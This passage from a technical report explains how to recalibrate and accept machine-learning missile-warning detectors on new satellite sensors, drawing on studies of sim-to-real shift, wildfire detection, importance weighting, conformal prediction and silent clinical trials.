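| Small convolutional network | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Network without fully connected layers | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085 |
| 18-layer residual network | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.020 |

Temperature scaling doubled the small network's calibration error. The network had classified every validation image correctly, so the validation log loss kept falling as the temperature approached zero, the failure that Mattei and Loureiro analysed. The search stopped at a temperature of 0.031, which multiplies every logit by 32. On the test images, where the network was 97.9 percent accurate, the log loss rose from 0.08 to 0.51.

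Accuracy at a new viewing angle can also drop without any sign of it in the data from the old one. The network without fully connected layers classified the training and validation images almost perfectly. It classified 93 percent of the test images correctly one pass through the data before the end of training, but only 76 percent after the last pass.

The Gaussian-process corrections look better in every row, but the best version differed from network to network. Choosing it required the test labels, which nobody has for a new sensor. To avoid this choice, Lee and Kim designed a version that combines all the layers. It gave the best result for the first two networks, but a single-layer correction had the lowest error for the third. The differences are also small for the two networks that were already well calibrated.

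### From simulation to a real arena

Nobody can record a large nuclear attack in advance, so some of an attack detector's training data must be simulated. A 2026 test on search-and-rescue (SAR) robots shows how a correction fitted on simulated data can fail. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two networks that identify terrain, using computer-generated pictures of a disaster arena and photographs of a physical version of the arena. They fitted every correction on the simulated pictures.

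| Network | ECE in simulation | ECE on photographs | ECE on photographs after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.067 |
| Object segmenter | 0.448 | 0.035 | 0.642 |

For the terrain classifier, the correction carried over well from simulated to real pictures. The classifier was extremely overconfident on both, and its accuracy fell only from 60 to 58 percent, so one large temperature, about 12, suited both.

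The object segmenter, which labels individual pixels, labelled 6 percent of the pixels in simulation but only 1 percent in the photographs. It left out the rest because its confidence was below a threshold. Argüello Ron and colleagues computed ECE only on labelled pixels whose true terrain type was one of the network's classes. On these pixels in the photographs, the segmenter was 98.5 percent accurate and its confidence was close to 100 percent, so it seemed to become almost perfectly calibrated.

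Temperature scaling then raised the error 18-fold. The fitted temperature of about 19 suited the simulated pictures, where the segmenter was right on only 54 percent of the scored pixels. On the photographs, the same temperature lowered the average confidence to about 34 percent, although the segmenter was right on almost all the scored pixels.

A missile detector can mislead testers in the same way if a filter discards weak tracks before the classifier scores them. Suppose five missiles are launched in a month and a new sensor's filter passes only the brightest, which the classifier scores at 99 percent. The scored tracks would look well calibrated, but the calculation would leave out four missiles. Testers therefore need to compare the scored launches with an independent list of all launches.

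The study also supports resampling whole episodes instead of single tracks when calculating confidence intervals. The terrain classifier's ECE was 0.018 higher on photographs than in simulation. When the researchers treated each small patch of a picture as independent, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.005 to 0.032, which suggests a real change. When they resampled whole pictures, it ran from −0.022 to 0.059, so the change might be zero.

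The same study also tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one a chosen share of the time. For the terrain classifier, the standard version always returned all five possible classes, so its sets were useless even though they always contained the right answer. Another version adjusts itself as it learns which sets missed the right answer. Its sets contained the right answer at rates within 0.8 percentage points of the 95, 90 and 80 percent targets, but it needs to be given the right answer soon after each prediction.

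Conformal prediction has another weakness for rare events. A detector that always returned only "false track" would be right for 99.9 percent of tracks, so it would meet a 99 percent target while missing every missile. Testers would have to set a separate target for real launches.

### Infrared satellites that look for fires

Wildfire detection from orbit resembles missile warning because both look for small hot spots in infrared images, where most hot spots are something else. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on board nine commercial satellites. Fires make up 0.018 percent of the pixels in its training data, or about one in 5,500, which makes them rarer than real launches among tracks.

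The detector's most persistent mistake is confusing sunglint with weak fires. Reflected sunlight also caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Rötzer and colleagues expect that solving the problem will require more infrared bands or the positions of the sun and the satellite. Their expectation fits the argument for giving a missile detector physically different evidence instead of averaging more networks on the same evidence.

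Pretraining also improved fire detection. The researchers first trained a small network to fill in hidden parts of infrared images, a task that needs no labels, and then trained it to find fires. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fire pixels above others, was 0.689, compared with 0.551 for the same design without pretraining. The study measured only detection, so it is unknown whether pretraining also improves the network's probabilities. The study's term "uncalibrated" refers to the raw sensor brightness in its images.

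A rare event's base rate can also be unstable. Fire pixels made up 0.0058 percent of the validation data and 0.0112 percent of the test data, almost double the share, although the same satellites recorded both. If a detector were perfectly calibrated on the validation data and only the base rate changed, a test pixel that it scored at 50 percent would have a 66 percent chance of being a fire. A missile detector's base rate could change by much more at the start of a war.

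### How far the results carry over

The table groups the results by kind of shift. "Gain" means better calibration than a single uncorrected network. The last row comes from the calculations for the running example, in which a sensor becomes noisier.

| Kind of shift | Temperature fitted on old data | Ensemble | Bayesian methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage to photographs | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain with dropout |
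| Heavy damage to photographs | Some gain | Largest gain | Some gain with dropout |
| Scrambled advertising features | Worse | Much better log loss, similar ECE | Better log loss and ECE with dropout |
| New scanner, hospital or country | Best for single networks with unrelated images added | Gain over its members | Less robust than ensembles, according to Seligmann and colleagues |
| New radar viewing angle | Between a slight gain and twice the error | Not tested | Gaussian process halved the largest error |
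| Simulation to photographs | Error cut by 83 percent or raised 18-fold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Noisier missile sensor | Low probabilities become far too high | No change | Almost no change |

The result most likely to hold for missile warning is that a temperature fitted on an old sensor cannot be relied on for a new one. Fitted temperatures failed under shift on photographs, advertising records, radar images and robot cameras because overconfidence changes with the data, as it does for any classifier.

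The advantage of ensembles is less certain to carry over to missile-attack detectors. Networks in an ensemble probably disagree on corrupted photographs because each relies on somewhat different details. A noisier focal plane that changes every reading in the same way might not make them disagree. Ensembles should help more when a new satellite records unfamiliar backgrounds than when it measures familiar ones differently.

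The sizes of these gains do not carry over to missile-attack detectors. Most of the ECE figures above measure calibration only for the top class, which for an attack detector is nearly always "false track". A method that halves ECE on ImageNet might not improve calibration for the few hundred tracks that could trigger an alarm.

The image tests also had far more examples of each class. The six shifted mammography sets ranged from 498 to 108,369 images. At the Space Force's ratio of real to false tracks, samples of those sizes would contain on average 0.4 and 90 real launches, both fewer than the 200 events that medical statisticians want for a precise calibration curve.

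The wildfire satellites could supply a better test, because eight of the nine carry a newer instrument than the ninth. Rötzer and colleagues report results for the constellation as a whole, but their company could train a detector on the eight, run it on the ninth and measure the calibration of every method in the table on rare infrared events from a sensor it was not trained on.

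## How to recalibrate and accept a detector on a new sensor

In its first month, a new satellite records thousands of false tracks and about five real launches. Engineers can therefore quickly learn what false tracks look like on it, but not what missiles look like. So they first list what has changed, then test the detector on sensors that were not in its training data, run it on the new sensor without issuing alerts, refit it, and only then decide who may rely on its probabilities.

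### Write down what changed

Each difference between the old and new sensors causes one or more kinds of dataset shift, and each kind needs its own correction.

| Difference | Kind of shift | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit or viewing angle | Covariate shift | Compare unlabelled tracks from both sensors |
| More sensitive optics | Changed base rate, often changed signal meaning too | Count tracks and confirmed launches |
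| Noisier focal plane or new infrared band | Changed signal meaning | Use labelled tracks |
| New ground software | Usually changed signal meaning | Run the same old recordings through both versions |
| New foreign missile | Changed signal meaning, for launches only | Use test data or intelligence on the missile |

The wrong correction can increase the error. If only the base rate has changed, engineers can estimate the new one from unlabelled tracks and adjust every probability by the ratio of new to old class shares, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes. A simple version uses the average stated probability as the new base rate. On the noisier sensor in the running example, the stated probabilities add up to 25 launches a month instead of 5.4, so this method would raise the estimated base rate almost fivefold. For a track with a score of 5, the true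 probability is 15 percent, but the stated probability would rise from 99.3 to 99.8 percent. Repeating the calculation would raise the stated probability further.

A failed correction is also weak evidence about the kind of shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats each assumption as a separate hypothesis. It does not conclude that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed just because one weighting method performed badly, since the weights may have been poor.

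### Hold out whole sensors before fielding

To test how well a detector will be calibrated on a new sensor, engineers can train and calibrate it on data from all satellites but one, then measure its calibration on the one left out. They repeat this for each satellite, season and type of scene. This is a better test than holding out a random tenth of the data, as engineers often do. A random tenth is too easy because its tracks come from the same satellites, seasons and scenes as the training tracks. The held-out data must stay out of every step of training and calibration, including choosing features and rescaling inputs.

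The data that engineers hold out should differ from the rest in the same ways that the new sensor's data will. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, tested software that recognises human actions from recorded movement. For each recording, it returned a set of possible actions that should have contained the right one 90 percent of the time. The rate was 88 percent for people the software had never seen and 92 percent for new camera views. On recordings from a different collection, it fell to 50 percent overall and almost zero for the action with the lowest rate. Holding out only people and camera views would not have revealed this problem.

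The results from held-out sensors also show how uncertain a prediction for the next sensor is. Suppose six satellites, each held out in turn, need their log likelihood ratios multiplied by 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 0.95, 0.85 and 1.0. The average is 0.92, but a standard 95 percent prediction interval for a seventh satellite runs from 0.54 to 1.30. At the usual base rate, a track that the detector scores at 99 percent could then have a true probability between 31 and 99.97 percent. This calculation assumes that the seventh satellite is of the same general type as the other six, so the real range is wider for the first satellites in a new orbit.

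The season in which a test set is recorded matters because the sun's position changes through the year. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 depended on a particular alignment of sun, satellite and cloud, and a test set recorded between November and July might not have included that alignment.

### Run the detector silently

Once the satellite is in orbit, the detector should score every live track and store the scores where operators cannot see them. Hospitals test prediction software this way. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care or the institution's work. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital ran a model for six months on 1,052 admissions. Clinicians could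 not see the predictions, which researchers later compared with how long each patient had stayed.

Hiding the scores from operators helps keep the labels unbiased. An operator who sees "99 percent" beside a doubtful track is more likely to record it as real, which makes the detector look better calibrated than it is. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, gives avoiding this bias as the reason for running a model silently. Besides probabilities, the trial should record missing inputs, delays, and how often the detector receives tracks of a kind it cannot handle. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists the equivalent measures for models used on patients.

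American warning satellites already go through a trial period. When the first SBIRS infrared payload reached that stage in 2008, its live data entered the operational warning networks for the first time, according to *Highly Anticipated Tests* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But these trials are too short to produce a precise calibration curve, which needs 200 launches. The Air Force launched the second geosynchronous SBIRS satellite in March 2013 and accepted it in November, according to *Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). At the Space Force's 2023 rate, about 45 launches would have occurred in those eight months. DOT&E reports that the formal evaluation of the first geosynchronous satellite ran from 27 September to 11 October 2012, a period that would have included about three launches.

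Testers partly fill the gap with simulation. SatNews' *U.S.A.F. Space & Missile Systems Center… Almost Ready For Warfighters… (Satellite)* (2012) reports that they injected "stressing scenarios" during the first satellite's test campaign. There is also pressure to accept satellites quickly. The U.S. Space Force said it accepted the sixth satellite about 40 percent faster than its historic average, after a "very clean calibration campaign", which probably refers to the sensor's measurements, not to probabilities. A learned detector should therefore issue no alerts for some time after the satellite enters service, while operators assess the tracks as they did before.

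#### Events of known truth

Silent scores are useful only if someone identifies each track. As Hayes describes, Strategic Command's instruction already sorts announced American, Canadian and cooperative launches into three types. Sensors will probably detect the first two, and launches of the first type could become reportable events. The third type is sounding and research rockets, which the sensors might or might not detect. They are valuable because few other events show how the detector treats a faint but real launch. Missile tests and launches that ground radar has confirmed add more examples. For examples of false tracks, engineers can use known fires, volcanoes and aircraft afterburners, and sun glints whose time and place they can calculate.

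These events do not represent enemy missiles perfectly, because a space rocket is usually larger and brighter than a ballistic missile. Suppose the announced launches average a score of 8 on the new sensor, while missiles average 6. A detector fitted to the announced launches would report 50 percent for a score of 6, when the true probability is 71 percent, and 3 percent for a score of 5, when the true probability is 15 percent.

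Operators must also check whether low-scoring tracks were launches. In the running example, about one launch in nine scores below 50 percent on the noisier sensor. If staff investigated only the tracks above that mark, they would never count those launches. An independent list of launches, compiled from radar, other satellites and public announcements, prevents this.

### Refit the two halves of the likelihood ratio

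The false-track half of the recalibration takes days to measure, and the launch half takes years. On the noisier sensor, scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. A noise level estimated from n tracks has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value, and an average launch score estimated from n launches has a standard error of 1.5/√n.

| Time | Tracks, nearly all false | Error in the noise level | Launches | Error in the average launch score |
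|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 217 | 5% | 0.2 | – |
| One month | 6,500 | 0.9% | 5.4 | 0.65 |
| One year | 78,000 | 0.25% | 65 | 0.19 |

No one has to label the false tracks for this, because the few launches mixed in with them raise the measured noise level by less than 1 percent.

After one day of measurements, engineers can divide the log likelihood ratio by the newly measured variance and add back the base rate, as in the correction for temperature scaling. With a 5 percent error in the noise level, the detector could still report anywhere from 10 to 24 percent at a score of 5, where the true value is 15 percent. After a month, the range narrows to between 14 and 16 percent.

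The calculation takes three things about real launches on trust:

- Their average score is still 6. A dimmer missile or a different infrared band would break this.
- The extra noise spreads their scores as much as it spreads those of false tracks. This fails if the noise grows with the brightness of the source.
- Scores of both kinds follow a normal curve.

An error in the average launch score is serious. If launches on the new sensor averaged 4 instead of 6, the refitted detector would assign a probability above 50 percent to only 13 percent of them, instead of the expected 59 percent. With five confirmed launches, engineers could probably detect a fall that large, since it is three standard errors, but probably not a fall to 5.

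#### Keep the old data in the fit

With so few launches, engineers should not fit the new sensor's correction from its own data alone. Han and colleagues found that, for the hardest tenth of actions, the prediction set contained the right answer 75.7 percent of the time with 19 new labels per action, compared with 79.3 percent with the old data. The new labels gave better results than the old data at about 42 per action. Collecting 42 missile launches would take eight months.

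One compromise is to average the two estimates, weighting each by one over its squared error. Suppose tests on held-out sensors suggest that launch scores on a new sensor average 6, give or take 0.5, and scores from the first month's launches average 5, give or take 0.65. The weighted average is 5.6, give or take 0.4. Data from the old satellites can make the second estimate more precise. If both sensors record the same launches, and the new score equals the old one plus extra noise, the difference between the two scores varies less than the new score. This reduces the error after a month from 0.65 to 0.48.

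#### When the background has heavier tails

The assumption that scores follow a normal curve is the hardest to check, because it matters most where there are fewest tracks. Suppose 1 percent of false tracks on the new sensor are glints, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, twice that of the rest. The overall standard deviation rises only from 1.50 to 1.52, far too little to notice in a day. An engineer who fits a single normal curve gets the values in the middle column.

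| Score | Detector refitted with a normal curve | Correct, with the glints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 12% |
| 6 | 66% | 45% |
| 7 | 96% | 66% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 70% |

The true probability that a track is a missile never exceeds 71 percent, however high the score, because glints produce extreme scores about as readily as missiles do. Evidence of this takes a month or two to build up, since false tracks score above 6 nearly twice a month with glints and once every few months without them.

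Engineers can count false tracks instead of relying on the curve. If none of n false tracks has scored above some level, the true share above it could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Half of all launches score above 6. If a month produces 6,500 false tracks and none scores above 6, the share could still be as high as 3/6,500. The counts then support a likelihood ratio of only about 1,080 for a score above 6, and a 47 percent probability that the track is a launch. A year without a false track above 6 would support 92 percent. Supporting 99 percent would take nine years, longer than the planned life of a low-orbit satellite. Any probability higher than the counts support depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and an officer should know that.

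Refitting also cannot restore information that the new sensor does not collect. The detector assigned a probability above 50 percent to 97 percent of launches on the old sensor, but to only 59 percent on the noisier one, even with a perfect correction. That correction does reduce false alarms at the 50 percent threshold from 17 a month to about one every two months.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot do

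Several methods try to recalibrate a detector using tracks that nobody has identified. The best known is importance weighting. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use the standard definition of an old track's weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Nobody knows these two densities for complicated inputs, so engineers usually estimate the ratio with a second classifier. They mix old and new tracks and train it to tell which sensor each track came from. If it gives track x a probability c(x) of being new, the weight is

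w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of tracks. With equal numbers, a track that looks 80 percent likely to be new gets a weight of 4. Correct weights average 1 over the old data, which is a useful check.

If the second classifier separates the old data from the new almost perfectly, the two sets hardly overlap, and weighting cannot supply examples that the old data lack. This happened in the disaster-arena test by Argüello Ron and colleagues, where the classifier separated simulated pictures from photographs with a ranking score of 0.999 out of 1.

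Weighting also wastes data, and the effective sample size measures how much:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the earlier example, a new orbit gave cloud tracks a weight of 1.6 and ocean tracks 0.4. With equal numbers of each, the effective sample size is 74 percent of the real one, so 100 old launches count as about 74. That loss is worth accepting because the same input still implies the same probability of a launch. The method fails in two ways on the noisier sensor.

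#### The score has changed its meaning

Importance weighting changes how much each track from the old sensor counts, but not its label. On the old sensor, 99.3 percent of tracks with a score of 5 were real. Giving all those tracks a weight of 6 or 600 doesn't change that share, so the weighted correction leaves the detector's output unchanged, even though the correct figure on the new sensor is 15 percent.

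#### The weights have infinite variance

For a false track with score s, the weight for the noisier sensor is (1/1.5) × e^(0.278 s²). It is 0.67 at a score of 0, 8 at 3, 57 at 4 and about 700 at 5. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives the general formula for two normal curves and shows that the weights have no upper limit whenever the new curve is wider.

Large weights are tolerable if their average square is finite, the condition that *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives for a weighted classifier to converge. The average square of the weights over the old data is the integral of p_new²/p_old, which here is proportional to

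∫ e^(s²/2 − s²/σ²) ds

where σ is the new standard deviation and the old one is 1. The exponent is negative only if σ² is below 2. Cortes and colleagues state the same rule for any pair of normal curves, namely that the old standard deviation must exceed 0.71 times the new one. In the running example σ² is 2.25, so the integral is infinite.

In practice, the weighted estimate depends on whether a few rare false tracks happen to appear in the old data. About 25 false tracks a month score above 4 on the new sensor, compared with about one every five months on the old one. An engineer who weights a month of old data will usually find none and conclude that such tracks never occur. In the unusual month that contains one, it gets a weight of 57 or more. Cortes and colleagues describe a more extreme case, where the new standard deviation is ten times the old. The largest weight in a sample of m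 points is then close to m, so one point can count for as much as all the others together. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) shows that the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the old data cover less of the new.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem here. For a typical month of 6,500 old tracks, it is a little over half that number, which looks adequate because the sample is missing the tracks that would sharply reduce it. Engineers should also compare the spread of old and new scores directly.

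#### Matching confidence levels

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, avoid weights. They prove that under covariate shift, a stated probability stays as accurate as before if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability in both sets of data. The mix of inputs may otherwise change freely. In the example, the new orbit broke this condition for tracks scored at 70 percent, because their average true probability fell from 70 to 58 percent.

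One method adds a second output to the network, which estimates the true probability for each input. At each confidence level, training penalises any difference between the average estimate on the old data and the average on the new data. The new data need no labels. For a small network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the method reduced calibration error from 61.9 to 21.5 percent. Temperature scaling left the error at 61.3 percent, and a weighting method raised it to 63.7. The improvement is large, but 21.5 percent is still poor, and calibration with labelled house numbers reduced the error to about 1 percent.

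Dong and colleagues assume that the same input has the same label probabilities before and after the shift. With the noisier sensor, the second output would still learn from old tracks, where a score of 5 means a probability of 99.3 percent. It would give that probability on both sensors, so there would be no difference to penalise and the method would correct nothing.

#### Weighted conformal prediction

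Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of a probability, also has a weighted version:

1. For each old labelled track, the software computes an error score, one minus the probability that the detector gave to the right answer.
2. It weights these error scores by w(x).
3. It finds the cut-off below which 90 percent of the weight lies.
4. For a new track, it returns every answer whose error score is below the cut-off.

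If the weights are exact and the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed, the set contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee is an average over all tracks and does not give the probability of any one answer. A track whose set contains only "real launch" might have a 60 percent or a 99.9 percent probability of being one, so a commander who acts at 90 percent cannot tell from the set whether to act.

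*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) adapts conformal calibration to cases where a new sensor replaces an old one. The method needs events that both sensors recorded, but no labels for them. A network learns from these pairs to convert an old reading into the matching new one. Engineers then convert all their labelled old data and calibrate the detector on the result. The method also compares the detector's uncertainty on converted readings with its uncertainty on real new ones, and widens the prediction sets if the two differ.

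In 11 of 328 test settings, calibration on converted data alone fell short of its target by more than one percentage point. The check fixed all 11 but made the sets of predicted categories 1.8 times as large. When the old sensor was a radar and the new one a colour camera, the corrected sets contained the right category 99.9 percent of the time but averaged 2.5 categories, compared with an average of one without the correction.

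Legacy and new satellites will watch the same launches for years, so paired recordings should be easy to collect. But a network that learns to predict the new reading from the old one learns the typical new reading, without the random error. Converted tracks in the running example would therefore keep the old standard deviation of 1, and calibration on them would again give 99.3 percent at a score of 5. Doula's check would detect the problem, because the gap it measures would be about 0.13 for a month of tracks from each sensor, more than the 0.10 error that a 90 percent target allows. It would then return the most cautious sets it can form, rather than a probability.

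#### Limits that more data cannot remove

Doula also proves that, without labels from the new sensor, any method that guarantees 90 percent coverage whatever the relationship between inputs and answers must, in the worst case, return at least 90 percent of the possible answers on average. A detector with two possible answers would then return an average of at least 1.8 per track, so most tracks would be labeled "real or false".

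Han and colleagues reach a similar result for each class separately. They construct two scenarios with identical unlabelled data but different correct thresholds, so unlabelled data alone cannot show which threshold is right. A similar problem arises in missile warning. If launches on the new sensor averaged a score of 4 instead of 6, the detector would miss more missiles, and the number of tracks scoring above 6 would fall from about 2.9 to 0.7 a month. The number would fall by the same amount if the detector were working properly but launches dropped from five a month to one.

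These proofs cover the worst case, so a method can still succeed without labels if engineers have good reason to believe a particular assumption, such as that each input means the same thing as before. Han and colleagues recommend stating that assumption first, then collecting labels if nobody can defend it. They calculate that their method needs at least 42 labeled launches and 42 labeled false tracks to guarantee 90 percent coverage of both with 95 percent confidence. Collecting that many launches would take about eight months. For 99 percent coverage, the method needs 437 launches, which would take almost seven years.

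### Set acceptance criteria in advance

Engineers and commanders should agree on the criteria before the silent run begins, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. Accuracy alone is a poor criterion, since both networks that Argüello Ron and colleagues tested could have passed an ordinary accuracy test despite their faults. The criteria suggested below use times calculated from the Space Force's 2023 launch rate.

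| Check | Condition for passing | How soon it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities against confirmed launches | Difference no larger than chance explains | One month for a fivefold error, three months for an excess of half, 18 months for a fifth |
| False tracks above each user's threshold | No more than the probabilities imply | One to two months for glints like those above |
| Launches on the independent list that never received a score | A rate that the commander has accepted in writing | Several months |
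| Calibration slope among tracks above 1 percent | Whole confidence interval inside an agreed range, such as 0.8 to 1.25 | Years, unless held-out sensors support the estimate |
| All of these for each scene type | No scene fails | A full year, to include every season |

The condition on the slope is strict because a rule that passes the detector whenever the interval includes 1 would reward testers for collecting little data. A small sample gives a wide interval, which can include 1 even when the true slope is far from it.

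The choice of test events matters as much as their number. In its report on SBIRS testing in 2016, DOT&E asked for "comprehensive threat representation" and a rigorous design of experiments, which means planning test conditions so that testers can separate the effect of each one. For a detector, that would mean covering combinations of missile type, background and viewing angle instead of relying on whichever launches happen.

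A detector can be accepted for some uses before others. A theatre commander who acts when the probability of a launch reaches 5 percent could use the refitted detector on the noisier sensor fairly early. At that threshold, it would catch 83 percent of launches and raise about eight false alarms a month. An officer advising on nuclear retaliation needs probabilities above 90 percent to be accurate, and a month or two of data is not enough to show that they are.

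### Watch for drift in service

A detector that passed its acceptance test can lose its calibration as the sensor ages, software changes and adversaries build new missiles. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of software for joint-replacement surgery, recommends deciding beforehand which results will lead a hospital to retrain, restrict or withdraw a tool. Missile warning already has a similar rule. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction requires the theatre warning unit to stop releasing false reports caused by a system fault and, if necessary, to disable the links that distribute its reports until the fault is corrected.

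Drift shows up soonest in the scores of ordinary false tracks. One day's 217 tracks are enough to estimate the noise level to within 5 percent, so a 10 percent rise would usually show within a few days. Engineers should estimate the noise level only from low-scoring tracks, for example those below 3, and compare their scores with the low end of the old curve. A war adds many high scores but few low ones, so it would not set off the drift alarm.

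Other signs need a person to find out what happened:

- The sum of the probabilities moves away from the number of confirmed launches.
- Operators cancel more reports than the stated probabilities imply. Each cancellation is a label at no extra cost.
- Infrared and radar assessments of the same tracks disagree more often than before.
- More tracks lie far from anything in the training data.

Before changing the ground software, engineers can run a stored set of labelled tracks through both versions. If the scores differ, they should start again from the list of changes.

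### Choose the method by the kind of shift

| Kind of shift | Suitable method | Labelled launches from the new sensor | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar scenes | Separate correction for each scene, or importance weighting | None, if inputs keep their meaning | A scene has no counterpart in the old data |
| Changed base rate | Add the difference in base-rate log-odds to every track | A count of launches is enough | Signal meaning has changed too |
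| Noise weakens all evidence equally | Measure the noise on false tracks and shrink the log likelihood ratio | A few, as a check | Heavy tails, or launches change differently |
| Launches look different | Platt scaling on known launches, combined with results from held-out sensors | Dozens at least | Announced launches are brighter than missiles |
| Unfamiliar scenes or missiles | Ensemble or distance from the training data, as a flag for human review | No method replaces them | The new missile resembles familiar glare |

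When several rows apply, engineers should correct for noise before they correct for the base rate, because noise inflates the count of apparent launches they might use to estimate that rate.

### When to report no single probability

After refitting, engineers can calculate a track's probability under each assumption that the data have not ruled out. On the noisier sensor after one day, a score of 5 gives between 10 and 24 percent. That whole range is above a theatre commander's 5 percent threshold and below a retaliation adviser's 90 percent threshold, so the uncertainty changes neither decision, and showing a single number would do little harm. A score of 7 gives 93 to 99 percent with a normal curve, but 66 percent if 1 percent of false tracks are glints. The adviser's decision depends on which assumption is true, so the display should show the range of 66 to 99 percent and the reason for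 it, not just "97 percent".

Sometimes even a range is unjustified. There may be no confirmed launches from a comparable sensor, or the track may lie outside all of the detector's data, so nobody can defend an assumption about what a missile would look like there. The display should then report what the sensor measured and whether a second kind of sensor has confirmed it, without a percentage.

If the display withholds the detector's probability, officers under time pressure will supply their own estimate, which may be worse, and they could read a blank field as a low probability. The display therefore needs a distinct label, such as "not calibrated for this sensor", that nobody can mistake for "probably false". Operators should practise with this label before they see it in a real alert.
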